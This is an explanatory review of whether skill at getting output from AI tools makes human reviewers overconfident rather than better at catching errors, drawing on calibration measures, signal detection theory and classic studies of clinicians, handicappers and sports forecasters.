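# Skill with AI tools and overconfidence in human oversight

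## How skill, confidence and oversight are defined and measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having a person check an AI system's work well enough to find its errors and correct or stop them. It matters more as organisations adopt AI agents, which take a goal, plan the steps, change files or send messages on their own, and return finished work. A person still has to approve that work, and somebody has to choose that person. Whether skill with AI tools is a good basis for the choice depends partly on ability and partly on confidence, which psychologists measure separately.

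Suppose a manager asks the team's best prompter, who gets usable code and reports from the agent in the fewest attempts, to approve everything the agent produces. The agent will probably get better instructions and so produce better work to review. But the manager is also assuming that a person who is good at getting output will be good at noticing when it is wrong. If that assumption is false, the reviewer may approve work more confidently while letting through just as many errors, or more.

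Article 26(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes the usual candidates as domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, and oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Neither the Act's requirement nor this description mentions prompting skill.

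### Eliciting, knowing and verifying

Elicitation skill, or operator skill, is the ability to get useful output from an AI system by prompting it, refining requests and delegating tasks to it. Domain knowledge is knowledge of the subject the output is about, such as medicine or Python. Verification is the part of oversight that involves checking whether a given output is right. An experienced accountant may write clumsy prompts but quickly spot a wrong tax rate, while an AI enthusiast may get a polished spreadsheet from the same agent without knowing what the rate should be.

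Skill at eliciting good output from an AI tool and skill at verifying that output may develop separately, partly because people get different feedback on them. Users can usually tell when a prompt has failed, because the answer is off topic or the code does not run. When reviewers miss an error, they often don't find out at the time. Months of practice with a tool may therefore give a person a lot of correction on eliciting but very little on verifying.

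There is good evidence that working well with AI is a separate skill from working well alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The participants worked alone and then with a language model, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. A statistical model that gave each person separate abilities for working alone and with AI predicted unseen answers clearly better than a model with a single ability. The two abilities correlated at 0.64 in the subsample with the best data on solo performance, and solo ability left at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI unexplained. People whose prompts showed a better grasp of what information the language model had did better with AI but not alone.

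A manager can select for skill at working with AI, which the strongest solo performer may not have. But the ability that Riedl and Weidmann measured combines getting a good answer from the AI, checking it, and deciding whose answer to adopt. People's ability on questions that the AI could solve alone correlated at 0.80 with their ability on questions it could not, and Riedl and Weidmann take this as a sign of one general skill that includes error-checking. If they are right, people who work well with AI tend to catch mistakes. The score still doesn't measure how much of these people's advantage comes from catching mistakes, since a person can also reach the right answer by asking better questions.

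Finished work is an uncertain guide to the skill of the person who delivers it. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, point out that on a task the AI can do by itself, a candidate who pastes in the task and sends back the reply may score as well as a skilled user. They call the success rate of the strongest such shortcut the task's AI floor, written *c*. If *F* is the chance that a person can do the human part of the task, and everyone else falls back on the shortcut, the chance of passing is

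*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *F*.

With a floor of 0.5, half of the people who lack the skill still pass. For a person whose ability matches the task's difficulty, three such tasks give as much information as one task without a floor. A manager who ranks colleagues by the work they hand in has the same problem, because the top-ranked prompter may rank first partly because they happened to get tasks that the agent does well. Peh and colleagues work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of AI skill, but the algebra does not depend on that. They also cite 2021 research by Lehtinen and colleagues in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code had passed every test.

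Visible involvement is also an unreliable sign of checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as recognising when closer evaluation is needed and re-engaging at the right moment. It warns that a user can keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that call for judgement. One of the twelve regular AI users interviewed for the study said that even a long exchange could be mindless when it consisted mainly of replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". Prompt length is not a reliable sign either, because a short prompt may come from a careless user or from one who knows exactly what to ask for.

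Researchers comparing skilled with unskilled users mostly measure skill by asking people to rate themselves. AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI systems work and how to use and evaluate them, is usually measured with a questionnaire. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reports that 13 of the 16 AI literacy scales in a 2024 review by Lintner relied on self-report. Verí also pooled three studies in which the same people completed a questionnaire and took a test with right and wrong answers. The correlation between self-rated and tested literacy was 0.055 (95% interval −0.047 to 0.156). This estimate is rough because all three studies came from one research programme and the largest reported a correlation inconsistent with its p-value, but it gives no support for using one measure in place of the other.

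Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, got a similar result from 288 Taiwanese teachers. The teachers rated their agreement with statements such as that they were skilled in using AI applications for daily tasks. They also answered scenario questions, such as which classroom task called for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. Correlations between their self-ratings and their scores on these questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Some teachers overestimated their ability and others underestimated it. Researchers who sort people by self-rated AI literacy may therefore be sorting them partly by confidence, which is what a study of overconfidence needs to explain.

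Verí describes a better questionnaire, by Lau and colleagues, that asks people about their habits of checking and reflecting when they use AI. People who scored higher on it judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based assistant. It doesn't ask about prompting, but there are direct tests of that. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants wrote an instruction for an AI assistant in a fictional scenario, and a panel of language models scored it. The panel's scores agreed well with human scores (*r* = 0.83). Among the measures he reviewed, Verí found no validated individual test of the full set of skills for supervising an agent, which is the test the manager would need most. Those skills include limiting the agent's permissions, noticing when new evidence has made its plan out of date, and distinguishing its claim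 to have finished from evidence that the checks ran.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Here, confidence means the probability a person states that their own judgement is right. For example, a reviewer who rejects a report at 90% confidence is 90% sure that it contains an error.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that are correct: of the verdicts that a well-calibrated reviewer gives at 80% confidence, 80% turn out right. Overconfidence is average confidence above average accuracy, so

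overconfidence = mean confidence − share of judgements correct.

Averages can hide errors that cancel. Imagine a reviewer who is right 80% of the time regardless of how sure they feel, and who states 60% confidence on half of the verdicts and 100% on the other half. Mean confidence is 80% and the formula gives zero, yet the reviewer is 20 points off at each level. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, set out a finer index that takes the gap at each confidence level, squares it and averages the results:

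calibration error = (1/*N*) × Σ *n*ⱼ (*f*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ)².

Here *N* is the total number of judgements, *n*ⱼ the number at confidence level *j*, *f*ⱼ the stated confidence at that level and *c*ⱼ the share of those judgements that were correct. Perfect calibration gives zero, and the reviewer just described gets 0.04. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that apparent over- or underconfidence can be the best policy given a person's goals, for instance when confident mistakes have especially serious consequences.

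Sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their correct judgements from their wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUC, short for "area under the curve". To draw the curve they treat each confidence level in turn as a cut-off, and plot the share of correct judgements at or above it against the share of wrong judgements at or above it. The area has a plain reading, which Steyvers and Peters give: it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With ties counting as half,

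AUC = P(confidence when right > confidence when wrong) + ½ P(the two are equal).

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A person can be perfectly calibrated and have no sensitivity. If a reviewer gets 78 of 100 verdicts right and states 78% confidence every time, confidence matches accuracy exactly, but the AUC is 0.5 because the reviewer was equally confident in right and wrong verdicts. A manager who can recheck only 22 verdicts can't use the reviewer's confidence to choose them, and a random selection would include about five of the 22 mistakes. With an AUC of 1, the 22 verdicts with the lowest confidence would be the 22 mistakes.

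Fleming and Lau describe a hypothetical person who gets 60% of answers right, rating every correct answer as 90% likely to be right and every wrong answer as 80% likely. Mean confidence is 86%, so the person is overconfident by 26 points, yet the ratings perfectly separate correct answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 1). Anyone who learned this pattern could accept the answers rated 90% and recheck the rest. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that engineers can often repair an AI model's calibration afterwards by rescaling its confidence scores, whereas improving its sensitivity typically requires changing its architecture or training. Similarly, lowering all of an overconfident person's ratings can bring mean confidence into line with accuracy without helping anyone find errors.

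*Measuring metacognitive performance* notes that AUC does not depend on whether a person generally prefers high or low ratings, so it allows a fair comparison between a bold reviewer and a timid one. But AUC does depend on how well the person does the task. Fleming and Lau describe the extreme case of a person who is purely guessing and so cannot tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones, however good their self-knowledge. If skilled AI users had a higher AUC than novices, it might only be because they found the task easier. Researchers can deal with this by matching accuracy between the groups, or by measuring sensitivity relative to performance, which Fleming and Lau call metacognitive efficiency.

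A single overall self-rating supports weaker conclusions than a confidence rating for each answer. When people overestimate how many of 20 questions they got right, they may be generally reluctant to rate themselves low, or they may fail to notice their mistakes, and a single estimate cannot distinguish between the two.

### An invented example: one reviewer before and after practice

In this invented example, an agent produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong. A reviewer judges them all, practises with the agent for some months, and then judges another 100 outputs with the same mix.

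| Invented figures | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs caught, of 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Correct verdicts, of 100 | 78 | 81 |
| Mean confidence | 78% | 92% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 11 points |
| Wrong outputs among those approved | 10 of 78 (13%) | 15 of 91 (16%) |

The acceptance rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the human accepts, and here it rises from 85% to 95%. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the human judges correctly, and it falls by half, from 50% to 25%. Overall accuracy goes up all the same, because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by four to one. If *s* is the share of outputs that are right,

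accuracy = *s* × acceptance rate + (1 − *s*) × catch rate.

A reviewer's accuracy therefore depends partly on how often the agent is right. If the agent had been right only 60% of the time, the same acceptance and catch rates would have given 71% accuracy before practice and 67% after. The two accuracies are equal when the agent is right about 71% of the time.

After practice, the reviewer is more accurate overall, sending back eight fewer good outputs but letting through five more bad ones. The team is still worse off than before if letting a bad output through does more than 1.6 times as much harm as sending a good one back.

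The drop in the catch rate could mean that the reviewer has become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or merely more willing to approve. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these explanations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the monitoring of AI systems in these terms and makes it a precondition that the overseer can notice the relevant cues at all. Peh and colleagues apply the theory to checking AI-assisted work. In their formula,

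*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A larger *d*′ means better discrimination between wrong and right outputs. A second quantity, the criterion, is minus half the sum of the same two *z* values, and it rises as the reviewer needs more suspicion before rejecting anything.

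In the invented example, *d*′ barely changes, from 1.04 to 0.97, while the criterion more than doubles, from 0.52 to 1.16. The practised reviewer can tell good work from bad about as well as before but is much more willing to approve outputs. The catch rate is therefore not useful by itself, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches all 20 errors but also rejects all 80 good outputs. Rising accuracy and a falling catch rate also occur together in real data. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found this under one form of AI assistance, though they compared assisted with unassisted raters, not practised with unpractised ones.

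The reviewer was calibrated on average before practice and 11 points overconfident after it. These averages don't show whether the reviewer had any doubt about the 15 errors that got through. A second look at the low-confidence approvals would find most of these errors if they were concentrated there, but not if they were spread evenly across all approvals.

A common explanation for a low catch rate is automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Dissanayake and colleagues trace this worry, which predates language models, to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the observation that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. Later research found that reliable automation can make people complacent and reduce their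 monitoring. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that people who trust a system too little, or their own abilities too much, can instead override accurate outputs.

Automation bias concerns what people do, while overconfidence concerns what they believe, and either can occur without the other. For example, a tired reviewer may approve a wrong output while doubting it, and a person can be overconfident without using a machine at all.

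### What a study needs to test the whole claim

The claim is that skill at getting output from AI tools raises people's confidence more than their ability to catch errors. To test the whole claim, a study needs variation in that skill, a measure of confidence, output with known errors, and a design that separates cause from correlation.

Variation in skill means that some participants are good at eliciting output and others are not, and that researchers can tell which, preferably from performance. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, only people who scored at least 3 out of 4 on a prompt-writing task could enter the main study. That suited a study that needed competent users, but it removed the weaker prompters needed for comparison. Researchers should ideally measure confidence for every judgement, since an overall estimate can reveal overconfidence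 but not sensitivity.

Researchers can compute a catch rate only if they know which outputs contain errors. Everyone should review the same errors, mixed in with correct outputs. If people instead review outputs they prompted themselves, good prompters may see fewer and perhaps subtler errors than poor prompters, so their catch rates would not be comparable.

The hardest part is designing a study that isolates the effect of skill. People with a lot of AI experience may also differ from others in age, occupation and domain knowledge, and confident people may take up new tools sooner. Any of these could produce a correlation between skill and overconfidence. A study could avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to practise eliciting output and measuring their confidence and catch rate before and after.

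Few studies meet all four requirements. For example, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, met two of them by recording confidence on each of 20 logic problems with known answers. They measured AI literacy by questionnaire and correlated it with how well people judged their own performance, so their data can show whether the two are related but not whether skill with AI causes people to misjudge their performance.

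## Psychologists who read more of a case file and grew surer but no more accurate

Psychologists documented long before chatbots existed that people can become more confident in their judgements without becoming more accurate. *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (Oskamp, 1982; first published in 1965) describes how clinical psychologists commonly come to think they know a person well as they gather material about them, and eventually feel sure enough to make a diagnosis or predict behaviour. Oskamp asked whether accuracy rises with this confidence, and suggested that the relationship between the two might be a good measure of a judge's expertise.

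Nobody in Oskamp's experiment used AI or had to obtain the information themselves. The results therefore bear on whether confidence can rise more than accuracy, but the experiment didn't test whether skill at eliciting information causes this.

### Oskamp's experiment

The 32 judges were eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and six undergraduates. They read a case history of a man called Joseph Kidd in four stages, starting with a few basic facts and then following his life from childhood to the age of 29. After each stage they answered the same 25 questions about Kidd's behaviour, attitudes and interests, and stated their confidence. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right.

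| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New material | Basic facts | Childhood | School and college | Army and afterwards |
| Accuracy | 26.0% | 23.0% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| Mean confidence | 33.2% | 39.2% | 46.0% | 52.8% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 7.2 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 25.0 |
| Answers changed, of 25 | – | 13.2 | 11.4 | 8.1 |

By the end, the average judge expected to have about 13 answers right but had about seven. Confidence had risen by 19.6 percentage points and accuracy by 1.8, which is less than half a question. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, which adapts the staged design to laypeople diagnosing common illnesses, describes the accuracy of Oskamp's judges as improving "only modestly", a phrase that overstates the gain.

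The judges also changed fewer answers at each stage. If they had guessed at random among the five options every time, they would have changed about 20 of the 25 answers. They changed far fewer, so they evidently had fairly stable views of Kidd, most of which were wrong. Oskamp suspected that the judges had formed an impression early and used the later material mainly to confirm it. The figures fit that explanation, but people who remember their earlier answers, or who are tired of reconsidering them, would also change fewer.

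Oskamp found no reliable differences between the psychologists, the graduate students and the undergraduates. But one group had only eight people and another only six, so the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. Earlier studies that Oskamp cites had found experienced psychologists less confident than inexperienced ones. A footnote mentions that a faulty computer had shaken one undergraduate's faith. This single anecdote is very weak evidence that a recent failure can make a person more cautious.

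### Hard questions, a single case and repeated answers

Since accuracy stayed close to chance, the file may simply have contained little that helped with the questions. If so, the flat accuracy reflects the file more than how well psychologists use information. Hard questions also tend to make people look badly calibrated. *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) cites earlier work in which confidence matched accuracy better as the share of correct answers rose from 50% to about 75%. But the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why confidence kept rising, because a judge who learned nothing useful from the account of Kidd's childhood had no reason to feel surer after reading it.

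Using a single case is a more serious limitation. All 32 judges read about the same man, so if his childhood gave a misleading impression of the adult, it could have misled them all in the same way. To fix this, Oskamp would have needed more cases rather than more judges, preferably with some cases in which the later material did point to the right answers.

The experiment also lacked a group that answered the questions four times without reading anything new. Confidence might rise just because people have already thought about a question and committed to an answer. *Confidence and Accuracy in Concurrent and Predictive Judgments of Performance* (Paese, 1988) gives this possibility some support. In two experiments, 278 men used baseball statistics to predict the overall performance of 50 to 100 professional players, without being told how well they were doing. Their confidence rose with effort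 and with experience of the task, while their accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes stayed the same. The amount of relevant information had only a small effect on confidence, though Paese warns that this part of the analysis had low statistical power.

Paese's participants judged new players instead of answering the same questions again, so the experiments do not provide the control group that Oskamp's study lacked. They do show that practice without feedback can raise confidence by itself, which may explain some of the rise among Oskamp's judges. Later researchers mostly applied Oskamp's idea to other fields, especially sport, where many cases have known outcomes.

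### Horse races, football and basketball

In *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a talk to investment researchers, Slovic (1973) described a study of eight expert handicappers, who predict horse races from the horses' past performances and were better than chance at it. Slovic gave them a list of 88 variables, such as the weight a horse would carry and the number of days since its last race. Each handicapper chose the five variables he would most want, then the 10, 20 and 40 he would most want.

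The handicappers then predicted the results of 40 past races whose details Slovic had disguised. *Thinking about the information basis of analysis* (2012) quotes a description of this design by Richards Heuer, a writer on intelligence analysis. The handicappers predicted each race four times, with 5, 10, 20 and finally 40 of their chosen variables. Each race had ten horses, so random guessing would pick the winner 10% of the time.

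According to *Additional information*, a chapter on improving decisions, the handicappers were nearly calibrated with five variables: they expected to pick 19% of the winners and picked 17%. They still picked 17% with ten variables and with 40, but the share they expected to pick rose to 24% and then to more than 30%. Over 40 races, they would pick about seven winners each time, while the number they expected would rise from about eight to more than twelve.

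*Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), a blog post that reproduces parts of the talk, includes Slovic's breakdown of the individual results behind the average. With more information, three of the eight handicappers became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident, which is striking even though the sample is small and Slovic described the study as still in progress.

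Accuracy probably stayed flat in part because the handicappers had already picked the variables they thought most useful, so the extra ones added little. But the handicappers knew the order of importance, because they had chosen it themselves, and their confidence still rose by more than 11 points.

*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information. The psychologist Art Markman describes one of them in *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). In that study, experts on college football predicted the winners of games from performance statistics without knowing which teams were playing. They made five predictions for each game, the first after seeing six statistics and the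 others after each additional six, up to 30.

As the football experts received more information, their accuracy rose from about 63% to 67% and their mean confidence from about 68% to 79%, so their overconfidence grew from 5 points to 12. Their overconfidence grew even though they did far better than Oskamp's judges relative to chance, so it is unlikely that Oskamp's result was only a product of impossible questions. The study doesn't rule out an effect of repetition, because the experts, like the handicappers, predicted the same contests several times.

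A comparison between different people avoids that problem. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict professional basketball games. Everyone saw each team's win record and the halftime score, and half also saw the team names. Knowing the names made basketball fans more confident, and they believed it improved their predictions. But it made the predictions less accurate, because people who knew the names relied less on the statistics. Part of the reason was that they tended to bet on familiar teams against the odds. In an experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names earned less money but still believed the names had helped.

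A perfect judge would never do worse with the names, since the judge could ignore them. The fans did worse because they relied on what they knew about the teams in place of better evidence. Domain knowledge can therefore raise confidence while reducing accuracy, at least when it draws attention away from good statistics.

*Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* found a related effect in 19 experiments with 10,895 people. People who thought about the details of a game before predicting who would win gave less weight to the information that predicted the winner. The experiments ruled out inattention and fatigue as causes. Thinking about the details probably made them easier to recall, so people used them to predict the winner even though they were almost irrelevant.

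### When more information reduced overconfidence

Other experiments found the opposite. In *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, Peterson and Pitz (1986) asked some participants for a range instead of a single answer. Each person gave a low value, with a 5% chance that the true figure was below it, and a high value, with a 5% chance that the true figure was above it. Calibrated ranges would contain 90% of the true figures. The participants' ranges were too narrow, a form of overconfidence. But as they received more information, their predictions became more accurate and their ranges became wider, so more of the true figures fell inside.

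Two differences help explain the conflict with the earlier results. Extra information improved predictions in this experiment but did little or nothing for the handicappers. The participants also had to give a range, which means thinking about what else could be true, whereas the handicappers chose a horse and judged only how likely that one answer was to be right.

In *Confidence, Uncertainty, and the Use of Information*, Peterson and Pitz (1988) ran four experiments to test the distinction between confidence, the belief that a given prediction is correct, and uncertainty, which concerns the range of values a quantity might take. Both rose with the amount of information. Statistical theory implies that uncertainty should fall as people learn more, but participants thought of new possible outcomes when they received new facts. When they evaluated a particular prediction, they treated the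 facts as support for it. A person can therefore become surer of a favourite answer while thinking of more alternatives to it.

In the same experiments, extra information raised confidence more when each person saw several amounts of it than when each person saw only one. People who notice that they now have 40 facts instead of five may feel that they ought to be more confident, while people who see 40 from the start have no smaller number to compare it with. This is another reason for caution about the studies by Oskamp, Slovic, and Tsai and colleagues, which gave the same people more and more information and may therefore overstate how much confidence depends on the amount.

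Fischhoff and Slovic expected more information to create overconfidence and were surprised by their results. In their experiments, people studied some examples, judged new ones and stated a probability between 50% and 100% that each judgement was right. One group saw the right answers to the examples it studied, such as whether an American or a European had written a handwriting sample. Another group studied the same examples without the answers.

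| Task | Accuracy, with answers | Confidence, with answers | Accuracy, without answers | Confidence, without answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 77.0% | 74.5% | 53.3% | 64.5% |
| Stomach ulcers | 76.3% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| Share prices | 49.3% | 64.3% | 44.0% | 67.1% |
| Horse races | 41.5% | 60.3% | 39.1% | 65.1% |
| Children's drawings | 54.1% | 66.7% | 52.3% | 67.7% |

On handwriting and ulcers, people became much more accurate after a few minutes with the right answers. They also became more confident, but by less than their improvement justified. On the other three tasks, people learned little from the answers, and those who had seen them were no more confident than those who had not. Both groups were overconfident on these tasks. Some of this overconfidence was unavoidable, because people could not state a probability below 50% even though they got only about 40%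 of the horse races right. The groups were not strictly random, since people joined according to which session times they preferred.

These results show that more information doesn't always make people overconfident. Information that teaches people something can improve both accuracy and calibration, and useless information doesn't always raise confidence. The growing overconfidence that Oskamp, Slovic, and Tsai and colleagues found seems most likely when people keep adding material to a judgement they have already made and nobody tells them whether it was right.

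### Why amount and coherence feel like accuracy

People cannot observe their own accuracy when they make a prediction, so they have to infer it. Peterson and Pitz propose that confidence depends on noticeable factors that people believe affect accuracy, and the amount of information is one of the easiest to notice. More information is usually a reasonable sign of greater accuracy. *The role of actively open minded thinking* (2013) found that people who gathered more information performed better when the information was predictive. The amount of information is not a good sign of accuracy when new facts repeat what a person already knows, have little to do with the question, or are too numerous to combine.

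Tsai and colleagues conclude that people do not adjust their confidence for the mental limits that stop them from using additional information well. Inconsistency can be one such limit. When the handicappers in Slovic's study ranked the horses in the same race a second time, they often gave a different ranking, and they did so more often when they had more variables. The extra information may have helped them a little but also made their judgements less consistent, which would explain why their accuracy stayed the same. A handicapper who judges each race only once would not notice the inconsistency.

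Coherence, or how well the facts seem to fit together, can also mislead people. Markman suggests that as people see more statistics, they move from specific figures to general impressions, such as a view of a team's defence. Because the figures don't all support the same conclusion, having more of them also lets people choose more freely those that suit the story they already favour.

A calculation shows how easily a good fit can arise by chance. Suppose that someone studies ten past races and, for each, looks at several yes-or-no facts that are unrelated to the result and to each other. Any one of these facts has about an 11% chance of matching the results in at least eight of the ten races, or of being wrong in at least eight, which would be just as useful for a rule. With *k* facts, the chance of finding at least one such pattern is

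P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.109)ᵏ.

That is 44% for five facts and 90% for twenty. The more facts people have, the more likely they are to find a convincing pattern, even when no real pattern exists. Fischhoff and Slovic call this overfitting and had expected it to make the group with the answers overconfident. But that group was no more confident than the other on the tasks where the answers taught little, so overfitting to known results cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers concluded that even slight familiarity with a task gives people many ideas about how to do it, and that people assume these ideas are correct without testing them.

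Confidence sometimes depends more on how consistent the material is than on how much of it there is. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, people recommended whether two schools should merge after reading arguments for both sides or for only one. Those who read one side were more confident in their recommendations (0.71 against 0.65). When some of them later read the other side, their confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.67. The comparison was exploratory, and it doesn't measure accuracy because the recommendation had no right answer. But it shows that confidence can fall when people receive more material and answer again, if the new material conflicts with the old.

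### A hypothesis about long exchanges with a chatbot

A long exchange with a chatbot resembles Oskamp's experiment in some ways. The user forms a view early, receives more text at every turn, and often gets no independent check of the answer. The hypothesis is that the length and coherence of an exchange raise the user's confidence in the final output more than they improve the user's ability to find errors in it.

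Repeated agreement is one way this could happen. Suppose a user thinks an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and then the chatbot gives a reason that raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Three independent reasons of that strength would raise the odds to 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is 77%. But if the second and third reasons only restate the first, the right figure is still 60%. A chatbot's later replies build on the earlier ones in the same conversation, so a user who counts each reply as fresh evidence will end up too confident.

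The analogy may also fail because Oskamp's judges had to take whatever came next in the file, whereas a chatbot user can ask for a source, request the case against the answer, or run the code. The results could teach the user something, as the labelled handwriting samples did, or introduce a conflict that lowers confidence. Skilled users might be better at making these checks. But their skill may also get them more detailed and consistent material from each exchange, which would strengthen the signs that mislead people.

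A direct test would randomly assign people to have a short or a long exchange with an AI tool before reviewing the same output, then compare their confidence and the share of errors they caught. Given what Peterson and Pitz found, each person should have only one exchange, so that they can't compare the two lengths. Some of the long exchanges should only elaborate on the answer, and others should include evidence against it. If confidence rose only after the exchanges that elaborated, coherence would be the likelier cause. If it rose equally after both kinds, the likelier cause would be length or repetition.

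## When experience makes experts' confidence more accurate and when it does not

The judges in Oskamp's study read one man's case file in stages and never found out how accurate their judgments were. Professionals judge hundreds of cases over many years, so they have more opportunity to learn when to trust their judgment. Weather forecasters seem to learn this, but doctors and clinical psychologists learn it much less reliably. The likely reasons for this difference are also relevant to what people learn from using an AI tool every day.

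### Forecasting rain and diagnosing pneumonia

Murphy and Winkler's research in the 1970s helped make weather forecasters the standard example of a well-calibrated profession. A 1981 review of calibration research, whose abstract appears in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), found forecasters "quite well calibrated" and noted that they typically had several years' experience assessing probabilities.

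*Who's more accurate*, a blog post from The Behavioral Scientist, quotes a comparison from the book *Risk Intelligence*. When forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain the next day, it rained almost 90% of the time. When doctors gave patients a 90% chance of having pneumonia, only about 15% had it.

The doctors were probably those studied in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981). These physicians, who were treating possible pneumonia patients at an outpatient clinic, overestimated the probability of the disease. But they responded sensibly to how much the presence or absence of each symptom mattered, and they appeared to take correct account of how common pneumonia was. Their estimates therefore still carried information about which patients were more likely to be ill.

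Doctors also have a reason to estimate high, since missing a case of pneumonia usually does more harm than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because practitioners also overestimated in a survey, where no patient was at risk. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 primary care practitioners, who overestimated the probability of common diagnoses both before and after seeing test results.

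### Confidence that barely changed when accuracy fell

In 1959, Lewis Goldberg studied the diagnosis of brain damage from the Bender-Gestalt test, in which a patient copies geometric figures. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* reports that he compared clinicians with different levels of experience and found that experience did not always make their confidence better calibrated.

More recent experiments show that clinicians' confidence changes little with the difficulty of the case. In an online experiment, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They received each case in four steps, from the patient's history to the definitive test results, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 after each step. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their mean confidence was 7.2 on the easier cases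 and 6.4 on the harder ones.

The more confident internists were, the fewer further tests they asked for. A doctor who is confidently wrong may therefore be less likely to order the test that would reveal the mistake. There were only two hard cases, so the near-total failure may be due more to those particular cases than to difficulty in general. But dentists and dental students showed a milder version of the same pattern across seven cases in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*. Accuracy ranged from 70% on the case participants found easiest to 35% on the one they most often got wrong, while mean confidence on those two cases was 7.2 and 6.3 out of 10.

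Written cases leave out the patient, and perhaps some of the signs that would make a doctor hesitate. Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001) studied real patients in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?* Of the 270 patients who died in one hospital's intensive care unit over two years, 126 had an autopsy. The researchers sorted the doctors' diagnoses by certainty and counted the cases in which the autopsy revealed something that would probably have changed both the treatment and the outcome.

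| Certainty of the diagnosis | Patients with a fatal but potentially treatable error |
|---|---|
| Complete certainty | 8.7% |
| Minor uncertainty | 10.0% |
| Major uncertainty | 10.5% |

Doctors' certainty was almost useless for identifying which patients had died with a treatable condition that the doctors had missed. However, there were only 12 such patients, so the study could easily have failed to detect a moderate relationship. The study also could not count errors in the 144 patients who had no autopsy.

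### Studies in which experience helped

In 1962, however, Oskamp had found that experienced judges' confidence was far more appropriate than novices'. The 1965 experiment was too small to contradict this.

In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026) showed 50 photographs of skin conditions to just under 70 people: medical students, residents (doctors training to be dermatologists) and certified dermatologists. For each photograph, participants chose one of three diagnoses, stated their confidence from 33% (a pure guess) to 100%, and then chose whether to do nothing, order tests, consult a colleague or start treatment.

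| | Medical students | Residents | Certified dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (points) | 14.8 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Link between confidence and being right | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Link between confidence and the decision to act | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

The two lower rows give gamma correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. If no two confidence ratings are equal, a gamma of 0.35 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.68, and 0.07 to about 0.54, which is close to chance. The students' confidence was almost unrelated to whether their answers were right or wrong. Part of the gap may be due to the task being harder for them, because sensitivity tends to fall when accuracy does.

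Most of the improvement in calibration came before certification. Residents and certified dermatologists did not differ reliably in accuracy, overconfidence or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but certified dermatologists based their decisions more closely on their confidence. Experience may therefore continue to improve how people act on their confidence after it stops making that confidence more accurate. However, the study compared different people at each stage, and the students who go on to become dermatologists may have been better calibrated to begin with.

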